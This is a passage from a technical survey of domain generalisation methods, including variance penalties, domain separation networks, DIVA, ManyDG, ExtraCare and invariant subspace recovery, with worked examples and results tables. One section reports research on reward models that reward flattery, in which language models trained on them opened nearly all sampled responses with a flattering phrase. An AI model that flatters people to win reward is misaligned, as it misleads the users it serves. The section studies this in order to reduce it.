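Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, use naturally occurring variations instead. They assume that the class causes the image through core features, which are class-conditionally invariant, and style features, such as brightness or posture, which are not.

Their method does not require domain labels. It requires some groups of images that show the same object and have the same class, such as several photos of one person wearing glasses. The model minimises

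average loss + γ · average Var(f(X) | Y, ID),

where ID identifies the person. If the model's outputs for two photos of the same person are 2 and 0, their variance is 1. If the outputs are 1.1 and 0.9, it is only 0.01. The penalty therefore discourages the model from using anything that varies between photos of the same person, but leaves it free to distinguish between people. It can't remove a style feature that never varies within a group.

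In two artificial problems with 20,000 examples, about 500 of them grouped, the penalty reduced the error after a shift in style from 51% and 58% to almost zero. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also prove that, for small shifts, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the standard deviation of the loss within groups. The weight of this penalty, γ, is the square root of the largest shift the developer wants to guard against. The developer still has to guess how large future shifts will be.

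### When one condition is not enough

Real datasets can contain several spurious attributes with different causal roles. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) proves that no single independence condition is valid for all the types of shift it considers. They tested this on photos of toys in which the lighting depended on the type of toy and each domain contained different toys. The correct condition required features to match across types of lighting within each class and domain.

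| Where the penalty matched features across lighting conditions | Accuracy on the new domain (%) |
|---|---|
| No penalty (ordinary training) | 65.5 |
| Across all images | 72.7 |
| Within each domain | 76.2 |
| Within each class | 79.7 |
| Within each class and domain | **85.4** |

Even the wrong conditions helped here, but accuracy fell below 40% when Kaur and colleagues gave a wrong condition too much weight. They chose settings using validation data that resembled the test domain, so these scores are probably higher than developers could expect in practice.

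A different problem is that predictive invariance can hold for an incomplete set of causes. In the earlier example of age, salt intake and blood pressure, suppose salt intake is unrelated to age and has the same distribution in every training hospital. A model that uses only age then has predictive invariance in training, but its predictions will be too low at a new hospital where patients eat more salt.

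Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, add a condition to exclude such models. They train an invariant part and a domain-specific part that together must keep all the information about the outcome. The two parts must also be independent within each class and domain. Putting salt in the domain-specific part would violate this independence, because among patients with the same blood pressure, older ones tend to eat less salt. An effect of blood pressure, such as a thicker heart wall, can stay in the domain-specific part because it is unrelated to age and salt once the blood pressure is known.

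The training objective has four terms:

- the loss of a classifier that uses only the invariant part;
- the loss of separate classifiers for each domain that use both parts;
- an IRM penalty on the invariant part;
- a penalty on dependence between the two parts within each class.

Only the invariant part and its classifier make predictions in a new domain. Salaudeen and Koyejo report similar average accuracy to other methods and better accuracy in the worst domain.

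They prove that the two conditions together recover exactly the causes of the outcome if the training domains differ enough. In the earlier example, the sum of brightness and contrast had the same relation to the diagnosis in both training hospitals. If brightness and contrast are independent and normally distributed with equal variances within each class, their sum is also independent of their difference. A model could therefore put the sum in the invariant part and the difference in the domain-specific part, satisfy both conditions and still fail at a new hospital.

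All of these methods assume that some features have a stable relationship with the outcome. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, consider cases where the way the outcome itself arises changes between domains. They require only that

P(Y = y | X = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ(x)),

where X is a suitable subset of the features, ρ_y is the same in every domain, and ψ may vary between domains but does not depend on the label.

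Suppose a blood value averages 10 in ill 60-year-olds and 4 in healthy ones at every hospital. Labelled training data provide these two averages. If the average among all 60-year-olds in a new hospital's unlabelled data is 7, their risk p must satisfy 10p + 4(1 − p) = 7, so p is 50%. The calculation is done separately for each age, so it works however the relation between age and risk changes.

The method fails if the blood value's relation to the disease also changes, or if the average blood value is the same in ill and healthy patients. It also needs unlabelled data from the new domain, so it is a domain adaptation method. Goddard and Xiang report that it consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with, in simulations and on data from a physical optical system.

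### Penalties in reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model may learn spurious features, such as length or flattery. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add an MMD penalty to the reward model's training loss, either across all responses or separately for chosen and rejected ones.

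In the flattery test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." began the chosen response in 80% of the training pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. The first row of the table gives the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase. The accuracies are for judging whether reviews that mention a misleading topic are positive, averaged over three topics.

| | No penalty | Marginal | Class-conditional |
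|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in all 50 responses (%, lower is better) | 92.7 | 62.6 | **19.8** |
| Accuracy on film reviews (%) | 73.9 | **88.0** | 57.6 |
| Accuracy on shoe reviews (%) | 67.0 | 65.3 | **82.4** |
| Discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | **0.058** | 0.084 |

The flattery result fits the theory, because the researchers added the phrase depending on whether a response was the chosen one. The label therefore caused the spurious feature, which made the class-conditional penalty the right choice. But accuracy on film reviews was much worse with this penalty than with none, so developers can't assume that it is safer. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) instead try to recover the non-spurious factors behind each response and train the reward model on those.

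*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model itself on pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. Ordinary reinforcement learning made responses more helpful but also increased the differences between groups, partly because the reward model gave identical responses different scores depending on the prompt. Four training objectives that connect the two prompts in each pair all slowed the growth of the bias, but none prevented it.

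### What can developers check without knowing the graph?

Developers can test whether features satisfy each of the three kinds of invariance in the training domains, but the results do not show which kind they should require. For example, in the two-input version of Coloured MNIST with equally common classes, the data look exactly the same whether the shape causes the label or the label causes the shape.

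If they have recorded an attribute, developers can also test whether it is associated with the outcome. Kaur and colleagues show that the data sometimes reveal the reason for the association too:

- If the outcome is independent of the domain given the attributes, the reason is selection.
- If not, but the input is independent of the domain given the attributes and the outcome, the outcome causes the attributes.
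- Otherwise, the reason is confounding.

These tests require that developers have recorded every relevant attribute, that all the associated attributes have the same type of link to the outcome, and that the causes of the outcome have the same distribution in every domain. If the last assumption fails, as it does when hospitals see different kinds of patients, developers can't tell from the data which of the three explanations is right.

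Developers then have to rely on what they know about how the data arose, and this can be ambiguous even for images. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen treat the class as a cause of the image, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, treat the core factors of the image as causes of the label. Either can be correct, because the label comes before the image if it records what was in front of the camera, but after it if it records what an annotator saw in the photo.

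Developers can avoid this question with a stress test, in which they edit an attribute realistically, for instance by swapping adjectives or changing a photo's brightness, and measure how often the prediction changes. This doesn't require knowing the causal graph, but it covers only the attributes they think of and can edit.

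## How do neural networks split features into an invariant and a domain-specific part?

Most of the methods described so far discard features that vary between domains. Others keep these features in a separate, domain-specific part of the representation. They nearly all follow the same recipe, in which a network computes two vectors from each input and training combines up to four losses:

- A label loss makes the invariant part predict the outcome.
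- A domain loss makes the domain-specific part identify the domain, or makes the invariant part look the same in every domain.
- A separation term penalises overlap between the two parts.
- A reconstruction loss requires the two parts together to hold enough information to rebuild the input.

The last two losses rule out useless solutions. Without the separation loss, the domain-specific part could copy the whole input. Without the reconstruction loss, it could be zero for every input, so that it avoids overlap with the invariant part but holds no information.

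### Domain separation networks

Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, applied this recipe to images. Their method is for domain adaptation. A shared encoder computes an invariant part c for images from both the source and the target, and each domain also has a private encoder that computes a domain-specific part p. A classifier predicts the label from c alone, and a decoder rebuilds the image from c + p. The training objective is

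label loss + α · reconstruction loss + β · difference loss + γ · similarity loss.

The similarity loss is either DANN's adversarial loss or an MMD penalty, and it makes c look the same in both domains. No loss trains p to identify the domain.

The reconstruction loss is the variance of the errors across the pixels of an image. If every pixel is too bright by the same amount, the variance is zero, so the network does not have to reproduce overall brightness.

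The difference loss separates the two parts. For each pair of a shared and a private feature, it multiplies their values for every image in a batch and adds up the products. It then adds up the squares of these sums. This discourages only linear overlap, so the loss can be zero even when a shared feature completely determines a private one. For example, if the shared feature is −1, 0 and 1 for three images and the private feature is 1, 0 and 1, the products sum to −1 + 0 + 1 = 0.

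| Accuracy on the target (%) | Handwritten digits to digits over photographs | Synthetic digits to house numbers | House numbers to handwritten digits | Synthetic to real traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 56.6 | 86.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| DANN | 77.4 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 92.9 |
| Domain separation network | **83.2** | **91.2** | **82.7** | **93.1** |
| The same, without the difference loss | 80.3 | 89.2 | 80.5 | 91.9 |
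| Labelled target images | 98.7 | 92.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

The network beat DANN on all four tasks, although two of the gains were small. Without the difference loss, it did worse than DANN on those two tasks, so having two parts did not help reliably unless training also kept them apart. When the decoder received only c, it reproduced the digits largely without their photographic backgrounds.

Bousmalis and colleagues used a small set of labelled target images, such as 1,000 in each digit task, to choose the settings for every method. Developers who need domain adaptation usually have no such labels. The researchers also tried choosing settings without target labels, but the results did not always agree with test accuracy.

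### Three parts in a variational autoencoder

*DIVA* (Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar split for domain generalisation. It is a variational autoencoder, a network whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. A decoder rebuilds the input from a vector drawn at random from this distribution, and a penalty keeps the distribution close to a reference distribution called a prior.

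DIVA has three encoders, which produce a class part z_y, a domain part z_d and a part z_x for everything else, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. The objective is

reconstruction loss + β · [KL_y + KL_d + KL_x] + α_y · label loss + α_d · domain loss.

Each KL term measures how far one encoder's output is from its prior. The label loss applies only to z_y and the domain loss only to z_d. DIVA needs only the z_y encoder and its classifier to predict the class of a new image.

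DIVA's priors help to separate the parts. It learns one prior for z_y per class, shared across domains, and one prior for z_d per domain, shared across classes. If z_y differed between domains for images of the same class, it would move away from its prior and KL_y would rise. The loss therefore encourages class-conditional invariance without an adversary.

The model also assumes that class and domain are independent, so each class makes up the same share of every domain. This does not hold for hospitals A and B. In their medical experiment, Ilse and colleagues chose patients with similar proportions of infected cells, citing the bound of Zhao and colleagues.

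DIVA averaged 97.2% accuracy on digits rotated by six angles, with one angle held out for testing, compared with 94.3% for DANN and 95.8% for the best other method. Its accuracy was above 99% for the four middle angles but about 93% for 0 and 75 degrees. Removing the 60-degree images from training lowered accuracy at 75 degrees to 73.8%, and adding them back without labels raised it to 80.6%. So the class part was not invariant to rotations well outside the training range, even with a separate part for rotation.

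The medical experiment used microscope images of blood cells, some of them infected with malaria, and treated each of ten patients as a domain. The average AUC was 0.958 for DIVA, 0.954 for DANN and 0.952 for ordinary training, but these differences are within the standard error. The parts looked well separated when images were decoded from one part at a time, with the colour of the cell in z_d, its shape in z_x and the location of the parasite in z_y. For one patient, whose cells had stained the same pink as the parasite, DIVA scored 0.821 and ordinary training scored 0.828. Colour was a clue to both the patient and the infection here, which makes it hard to assign to one part.

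### Treating each patient as a domain

A domain separation network needs a private encoder for every domain. *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) points out that each of these encoders would need a large dataset of its own. That is impractical if every patient is a domain, as in *ManyDG* (Yang, Westover and Sun, 2023), where one dataset has 2,702 patients. *ManyDG* therefore uses a single domain encoder for all patients.

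In ManyDG, v is the full feature vector and z is only the domain-specific part. (The capital Z of earlier sections stood for the whole representation.) A training step works as follows:

1. An encoder computes v from one of a patient's records x, such as ten seconds of brain activity.
2. The domain encoder computes z from v.
3. The same two encoders compute v′ and z′ from another record x′ of the same patient.
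4. A decoder predicts v′ from z and the label of x′, and predicts v from z′ and the label of x. The loss falls as the predictions point more nearly in the same direction as the true vectors. This is mutual reconstruction.
5. A similarity loss rewards z and z′ for pointing in the same direction.
6. An alignment loss pulls the average z in the batch towards the average v, so that the two kinds of vector are comparable.
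7. An orthogonal projection removes the component of v that lies along z, and a classifier predicts the label from the remainder.

The objective is the plain sum of the label loss and the losses in steps 4 to 6. For a new patient, the network needs only steps 1, 2 and 7.

Mutual reconstruction is meant to make z contain information about the patient but not about the label. Suppose x shows a seizure and x′ does not. Knowing about the seizure in x does not help to predict v′, and the decoder receives the label of x′ directly. Anything that both records share, such as the placement of the electrodes, does help. However, this shared information can still matter for the diagnosis. If one patient's seizures are always unusually strong, z may include their strength, because the label does not record it. The projection would then remove it.

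The projection splits v into a part parallel to z and a remainder perpendicular to it:

parallel part = (v·z / z·z) z,
remainder = v − parallel part.

For v = (3, 1) and z = (1, 1), v·z is 4 and z·z is 2, so the part of v parallel to z is (4/2) × (1, 1) = (2, 2). The remainder is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to z because 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Doubling z to (2, 2) would change neither part, because only the direction of z matters, so a similarity loss that compares only directions is enough.

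### Does ManyDG remove what is particular to a patient?

Yang and colleagues tested ManyDG on four medical tasks, with five random splits of the data for each.

| Score (%) | Ordinary training | Best other method | ManyDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying seizure patterns (accuracy) | 64.5 | 65.9 | **67.5** |
| Classifying sleep stages (accuracy) | 89.6 | 90.2 | **90.6** |
| Recommending drugs (overlap with actual prescriptions) | 48.6 | 49.9 | **51.8** |
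| Predicting readmission to intensive care (area under the precision–recall curve) | 70.4 | 71.7 | **72.6** |

ManyDG scored highest on all four tasks. Its lead over the best other method was significant for seizure patterns and drugs, but not for sleep stages or readmission, according to the paper's own statistical tests. On the seizure task, a version trained with only the label loss did about as well as ordinary training, and mutual reconstruction improved results the most of the added losses.

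It is less clear that the gains come from removing patient-specific features. The z vectors point in almost the same direction for every patient. The average cosine similarity between two of them was 0.977 for records of the same patient and 0.969 for records of different patients, or angles of about 12 and 14 degrees. The alignment loss also pulls the average z towards the average v, so the projection may mostly remove what all the feature vectors have in common.

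Yang and colleagues note that none of their losses pushes the z vectors of different patients apart. They compare this with a method for learning image features without labels, which also rewards only similarity and still works well. Small differences in direction could still carry information about the patient, but the accuracy gains do not show that they do.

Yang and colleagues also built a simpler network modelled on domain separation networks, with separate encoders for the patient and the label. It scored 59.5% on the seizure task, 5 points below ordinary training, and they report that its losses needed careful weighting. The same network scored 65.0% with losses based on cosine similarity, as in ManyDG. Changing the losses therefore made more difference here than moving from this simpler network to ManyDG, which added 2.5 points.

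### ExtraCare: the domain-specific part as a residual

ExtraCare, the method of Hu and colleagues, also uses a projection, but it starts from an estimate of the invariant part and treats what is left over as domain-specific. With unlabelled target records available in training, it works as follows:

1. An encoder turns a patient's history of diagnoses into a vector v, and a classifier predicts the outcome from v. An MMD penalty brings the average features of source and target patients closer together.
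2. A sparse autoencoder computes s = ReLU(Wv), where W is a learned matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds v as v̂ = Wᵀs. A penalty on s keeps most of its numbers at zero, so that each remaining one is more likely to correspond to a recognisable medical concept.
3. The matrix M = WᵀW defines a new way to measure lengths and angles. The ordinary product a·b becomes aᵀMb, which is the ordinary product of Wa and Wb.
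4. A projection under this new measure removes the component of v along v̂, leaving the residual z:

α = vᵀMv̂ / (v̂ᵀMv̂ + ε), z = v − αv̂.

5. A domain classifier learns to tell source from target patients using z. Unlike in DANN, there is no gradient reversal, so training makes z more informative about the domain.

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 1/√3 and 1, and v is (3, 1) again. Then s = (√3, 1) and v̂ = (1, 1), while M is diagonal with entries 1/3 and 1. Ignoring ε, vᵀMv̂ is 2 and v̂ᵀMv̂ is 4/3, so α is 1.5 and z is (1.5, −0.5). An ordinary projection would give z = (1, −1). Hu and colleagues use M because the directions the autoencoder learns can differ in scale and be correlated.

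In this construction, the reconstruction loss conflicts with the domain loss. The value of α makes v − αv̂ as short as possible under M, so z can't be longer than the reconstruction error v − v̂. If the autoencoder were perfect, z would be zero and the domain classifier would have nothing to use, so the method depends on imperfect reconstruction. Hu and colleagues give the reconstruction loss a weight of only 0.005, compared with 0.3 for the domain loss.

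ExtraCare also uses the sparse vector s to explain its predictions to clinicians. Setting one number in s to zero and recomputing the predictions shows which diagnoses depend on that number. For one patient, removing a single number mainly affected the predicted probabilities of anxiety and depression. Two evaluators with medical training preferred ExtraCare's explanations to those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder in 64% of cases, but they judged only 25 patients.

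### Results on hospital records

Hu and colleagues tested ExtraCare on two American health-record datasets. In eICU, which covers intensive care, the source and target hospitals were in different regions. In OCHIN, which covers community clinics, the target patients came from 2022 and 2023 and the source patients from earlier years. The F1 scores below combine the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. For diagnoses, the scores are averages weighted by how common each diagnosis is.

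| F1 (%) | eICU, next diagnoses | eICU, heart failure | OCHIN, next diagnoses | OCHIN, heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the source only | 61.1 | 72.8 | 63.8 | 74.9 |
| DANN | 62.1 | 74.3 | 66.8 | 76.1 |
| Best other adaptation method | 64.3 | **79.8** | 71.8 | 83.0 |
| ExtraCare | **68.6** | 79.6 | **74.1** | **85.4** |
| Trained on labelled target data | 69.7 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 86.5 |

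On eICU diagnoses, ExtraCare closed 87% of the gap between training on the source and training on the target, while DANN closed 12%. These figures may be optimistic, because Hu and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose which version of each trained model to evaluate. In one, they chose the ExtraCare version with the highest F1 on the test set, which would favour ExtraCare. In the other, they used validation data from the source to choose the version for every method.

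Their ablations on eICU diagnoses suggest that each component contributes:

- With an ordinary projection instead of M, the score fell from 68.6 to 67.6.
- Without the residual z and its domain classifier, it fell to 66.7.
- With an adversarial loss in place of the domain classification loss, it fell to 66.1.
- With only the label loss and the MMD penalty, it fell to 64.9.

The adversarial version did worse than the version with no domain classifier. So keeping domain information in a separate part worked better here than trying to remove it.

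ExtraCare still uses z when it makes predictions, because its label classifier takes the whole of v, which includes z. In a test in the appendix, Hu and colleagues trained the model on primary care patients and applied it to five other types of clinic. They then masked z by replacing v with αv̂, without retraining the classifier. The share of a patient's actual diagnoses that appeared among the model's top five predictions fell at every type of clinic, for example from 79.9% to 66.3% in mental health clinics and from 77.1% to 68.4% in school-based health centres.

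Masking z also lowered the predicted probability of generalised anxiety disorder for mental health patients from 25% to 16%, but barely changed that of high blood pressure. The classifier therefore relies on z, especially for diagnoses that are more typical of the new clinic. But the classifier learned from complete vectors, so some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar input. Retraining it on αv̂ would show how much label information only z contains.

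### Perpendicular parts can share information

ManyDG and ExtraCare both use perpendicular vectors to separate information, but two vectors can be perpendicular even when each can be predicted exactly from the other. Suppose the domain direction is (1, 1), and v is (2, 0) for every patient in hospital A and (6, 0) for every patient in hospital B. Projecting v onto the domain direction gives (1, 1) with a remainder of (1, −1) for hospital A, and (3, 3) with a remainder of (3, −3) for hospital B. The two parts are perpendicular for every patient, but a domain probe could identify the hospital perfectly from the remainder, which is supposed to be invariant.

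A projection can also remove information about the outcome. Suppose that ill and healthy patients differ by (1, 0) on average, and the domain direction is (1, 1). The projection removes the component of (1, 0) along (1, 1), which is (0.5, 0.5), and leaves (0.5, −0.5). The squared length of the class difference falls from 1 to 0.5. In general, the share of the squared length that remains is the squared sine of the angle between the two directions, which is 45 degrees here. This share rises from 0 when the directions coincide to 1 when they are perpendicular.

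Losing half the class signal may still be worthwhile if the domains differ greatly along (1, 1). The projection keeps all of the class signal only if the class and domain directions are perpendicular. Yang et al. and Hu et al. both report that linear classifiers for class and domain use nearly perpendicular directions in their data.

Hu and colleagues also give an argument based on information. If e is the lowest error rate with which any classifier could identify the domain D from z, and η is the MMD between the source and target distributions of v, they write

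I(D; z) ≳ 1 − h(e) and I(D; v) ≲ Cη²,

where I is mutual information, h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability e, and C is a constant. They conclude that training encourages domain information to concentrate in z rather than v, but they call these relations informal and not strict bounds.

The two relations can't both reach their ideal values, because ExtraCare computes z from v, so any information z contains about the domain is also in v. If the two domains are equally large and the best classifier identifies the domain from z with a 10% error rate, z contains at least 0.53 bits about the domain, and so does v. ExtraCare could at most concentrate the domain information in z rather than in αv̂, the other part of v. Making αv̂ and z perpendicular doesn't ensure this, as the example of the two hospitals shows.

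### Measuring leakage

The losses do not guarantee a clean split, so researchers check for leakage, meaning label information in the domain-specific part or domain information in the invariant part. For each part, they train one classifier to predict the label and another to predict the domain.

Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, ran this test on a variational autoencoder they had trained without labels. It has one shared encoder for the invariant part and one encoder per domain for the domain-specific part. In one dataset, each handwritten digit had a white square in the top left corner in one domain and in the bottom right corner in the other. In a second, the digits were red in one domain and green in the other. The researchers tested linear classifiers on new images from the training domains.

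| Accuracy (%) | From the invariant part | From the domain-specific part | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, images with squares | 84.5 | 36.2 | 10 |
| Digit, coloured images | 83.2 | 34.5 | 10 |
| Domain, images with squares | 55.6 | 100 | 50 |
| Domain, coloured images | 58.3 | 100 | 50 |

The invariant part held most of the information about the digit and little about the domain. But the domain-specific part predicted the digit correctly more than three times as often as chance, so label information had clearly leaked into it. The perfect score for identifying the domain is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because each domain has its own encoder and training pulls their outputs towards different averages, so the choice of encoder can reveal the domain.

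Chance is also the wrong baseline when outcomes are more common in some domains than in others. In hospitals A and B, the correct diagnosis alone identifies the hospital for 65% of patients, so a probe that reaches 65% from the invariant part may have found only information about the diagnosis. Likewise, a domain-specific part that contained only information about the hospital would still help to predict the diagnosis. Researchers could account for this by comparing the probe for the domain with one that receives only the true label, and the probe for the label with one that receives only the true domain.

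A low score can also mislead, because a linear probe detects only some kinds of information. Suppose a feature is always 0 in hospital A and is −1 or 1 equally often in hospital B. A linear probe couldn't separate the hospitals perfectly from this feature, but a probe that used its square could.

Researchers can also use a decoder to check the split, by combining the invariant part of one image with a domain-specific part from another domain. If the split is clean, the digit should stay the same while the square moves or the colour changes. Norman and Meir show examples where this works for the training domains. A new domain has no encoder of its own, so for its images they averaged the outputs of the existing domain encoders. This worked reasonably well when the square appeared in a new corner, but failed when the digits were blue, a colour absent from the training images.

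## When can the true split be recovered from data?

A split can pass every check in the training domains and still be wrong, because a different split might pass the same checks. Even unlimited data cannot show which split is correct unless the true split is identifiable, meaning that no other split would produce the same distribution of data. Most networks that train an invariant part and a domain-specific part with a combination of losses do not guarantee identifiability.

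### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose that the severity of a disease and the brightness of the image together determine a scan, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Ideally, an encoder would output severity and brightness separately. But it could also output

u = (brightness + severity)/√2 and v = (brightness − severity)/√2,

which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. These two numbers are also independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and they determine the scan just as well. A model built on u and v therefore fits the data exactly as well as one built on severity and brightness, although a brighter lamp changes both of its outputs.

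Locatello, Bauer and colleagues prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible transformations that mix every factor with every other one and leave the overall distribution unchanged. This is easy to see for normal distributions because rotation preserves them, but the theorem also covers distributions that rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

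A method can still succeed if its built-in preferences happen to suit the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets whose true factors they knew. A later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), reports that the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variance in the results. Settings and random seeds seemed to matter more, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

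Domain labels can remove the ambiguity. Suppose brightness has a variance of 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B, while severity has the same distribution in both. Then u and v are uncorrelated in A but have a correlation of 0.6 in B, so they no longer fit a model with independent factors. Up to scale, severity is also the only combination of the two factors with the same distribution in both hospitals.

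Domain labels can't separate factors from each other if their distributions never change. If severity and age both have the same normal distribution in every hospital, any rotation of the two fits the data equally well. We can then recover the invariant part only as a block, so we have all of its information but don't know which number stands for which factor. This is enough for prediction, because a flexible classifier can work with any invertible transformation of the block. A more serious problem arises if brightness happens to have the same distribution in all the training hospitals, because it would then end up in the invariant block too.

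### Following the class means

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, start from the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the input is a linear mixture of invariant and spurious features. Here "invariant" means class-conditionally invariant. If the average input of ill patients differs between two hospitals, only the spurious features can be responsible, so the difference points along a spurious direction. The first version of their method, invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), is called ISR-Mean and uses this fact directly:

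1. Compute the average input of ill patients in each training hospital.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ, using principal component analysis.
3. Keep only the directions perpendicular to them.
4. Project all the data onto the remaining directions and train an ordinary linear classifier.

Suppose the two measurements are x₁ = c + s and x₂ = s, where c is invariant and s is spurious. Among ill patients, c averages 2 in both hospitals, while s averages 1 in A and 3 in B. For healthy patients, all these averages have the opposite sign. The average ill patient is then at (3, 1) in A and (5, 3) in B. The difference is (2, 2), and projecting onto the perpendicular direction (1, −1) gives x₁ − x₂ = c. At a new hospital where s averages −3 among ill patients, x₁ averages −1, which wrongly suggests that they are healthy, but x₁ − x₂ still averages 2.

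With two hospitals, ISR-Mean can find only one spurious direction. In the earlier example, the average brightness and contrast for ill patients were (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the difference is (1, −1) and ISR-Mean would wrongly keep the sum of brightness and contrast. In general, ISR-Mean needs one more training domain than there are spurious features, the same number as IRM. The averages must also be spread out, because a third hospital whose average lies on the line through the first two adds no new direction.

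The second version, ISR-Cov, compares within-class covariance matrices instead of means. Suppose that among ill patients, c has a variance of 1 in both hospitals, and s has a variance of 1 in A and 4 in B. From A to B, the variance of x₁ rises from 2 to 5, while the variance of x₂ and the covariance of x₁ and x₂ both rise from 1 to 4. The variance of any combination ax₁ + bx₂ therefore rises by 3(a + b)², which is zero only if b = −a. So ISR-Cov also finds x₁ − x₂.

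ISR-Cov can recover the true split from two domains, however many spurious features there are. This relies on the model's strong assumption that all the spurious features in a domain have the same variance. If this variance differs between two domains, it differs for every spurious feature. In practice, a new scanner might change the variance of brightness but not of contrast, and ISR-Cov would then treat contrast as invariant.

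*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extends ISR-Mean to more than two classes and to numerical outcomes. With k classes, each new domain can reveal k spurious directions instead of one, as long as the class means move in different directions.

| Version | Training domains needed for dₛ spurious features | Example with 500 spurious features |
|---|---|---|
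| ISR-Mean, two classes with opposite means | dₛ + 1 | 501 |
| ISR-Multiclass, k classes | dₛ/k + 1, rounded up | 51 with ten classes |
| ISR-Regression | dₛ + 1 | 501 |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 |

These guarantees assume unlimited data in each domain. They also assume that every spurious feature varied between the training domains, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If all the training hospitals used the same brand of scanner, no version of ISR could identify the features that depend on the brand. Unlike IRM, ISR can't get stuck in a poor solution during training, because it needs only a standard matrix calculation and an ordinary linear classifier.

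### How well ISR works

In simulations with five invariant and five spurious features, ISR-Mean matched the best possible invariant classifier once it had at least six training domains, as the theorem predicts. ISR-Cov needed only two if the spurious variances differed. On some tasks, IRM needed more domains than ISR-Mean.

Images and text are not linear mixtures of features, so the researchers applied ISR to the last hidden layer of trained networks and replaced only the final classifier. They used three datasets, each with a known misleading attribute, and treated each value of the attribute as a domain. The attribute is the background (land or water) in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA (where the task is to identify hair colour), and the presence of negation words such as "no" or "never" in MNLI. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of class and attribute. GroupDRO trains the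 whole network to do well on the worst combination.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | With ISR-Mean | With ISR-Cov | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 | **90.8** |
| CelebA | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 | **88.2** |
| MNLI | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 | **78.4** |

ISR greatly improved ordinarily trained networks, and it takes much less compute than training a new network. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean reached 73.4% when only 10% of the training images had domain labels. But GroupDRO did better on all three datasets, and adding ISR to it changed its scores by only −0.4 to +2.7 points.

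These results also provide little evidence about new domains, because the test data had the same attributes as the training data. With two domains and the two-class model, the theorem for ISR-Mean covers only one spurious direction, but a difference in background probably affects many features of a network. So the gains show that ISR is useful, but not that it recovered the true split.

### When the relationship itself changes over time

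ISR assumes that some features keep the same distribution within each class. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2024) considers a numerical outcome whose relationship with the inputs changes over time, so no set of measurements may have predictive invariance. Its method, ISD, splits the coefficients of a linear model into a constant part and a residual part that may change.

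In their two-dimensional example, the coefficient of x₁ falls from 3.60 to 1.87 over the recorded history, and the coefficient of x₂ rises from 0.23 to 1.23. Neither is constant. But if we rotate the axes by 30 degrees and define

r = 0.87x₁ − 0.5x₂ and c = 0.5x₁ + 0.87x₂,

the model becomes

outcome = (3 − 2t)·r + 2c + noise,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The coefficient of c is always 2, and only the coefficient of r changes.

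ISD finds these directions by joint block diagonalisation. It computes the covariance matrix of the inputs in many short periods and looks for a single rotation that gives all the matrices the same block structure, with zeros outside the blocks. Inputs in different blocks are then uncorrelated in every period. ISD checks which blocks have coefficients that stay constant. These blocks form the invariant part, and the others form the residual part. In the example, r and c each form their own block.

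The blocks have to be uncorrelated so that ISD can use the constant part alone. If c were correlated with r, a regression on c alone would pick up some of the effect of r, and the coefficient on c would change whenever the coefficient on r did.

With no labelled data from the new period, ISD predicts 2c, the constant part of the relationship. If r and c both have a variance of 1, this explains 4 units of the outcome's variance at any time. An ordinary regression on the whole history would predict about 2r + 2c, which explains 8 units on average over the history. But if the coefficient of r later falls to −1, the same regression explains −4 units, which is worse than always predicting the average outcome. ISD's prediction is less accurate than the regression while the old relationship lasts, but it can never do worse than predicting the average.

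ISD subtracts 2c from the outcome and uses a small amount of recent labelled data to estimate only the coefficient of r. The benefit is larger when there are more inputs. In one simulation with ten inputs, seven of the ten directions had constant coefficients, so ISD had to estimate only three coefficients from each window of 30 recent observations. The extra error from estimating coefficients is roughly proportional to their number, so estimating three instead of ten should reduce it by about 70% if the history is long enough to determine the other seven.

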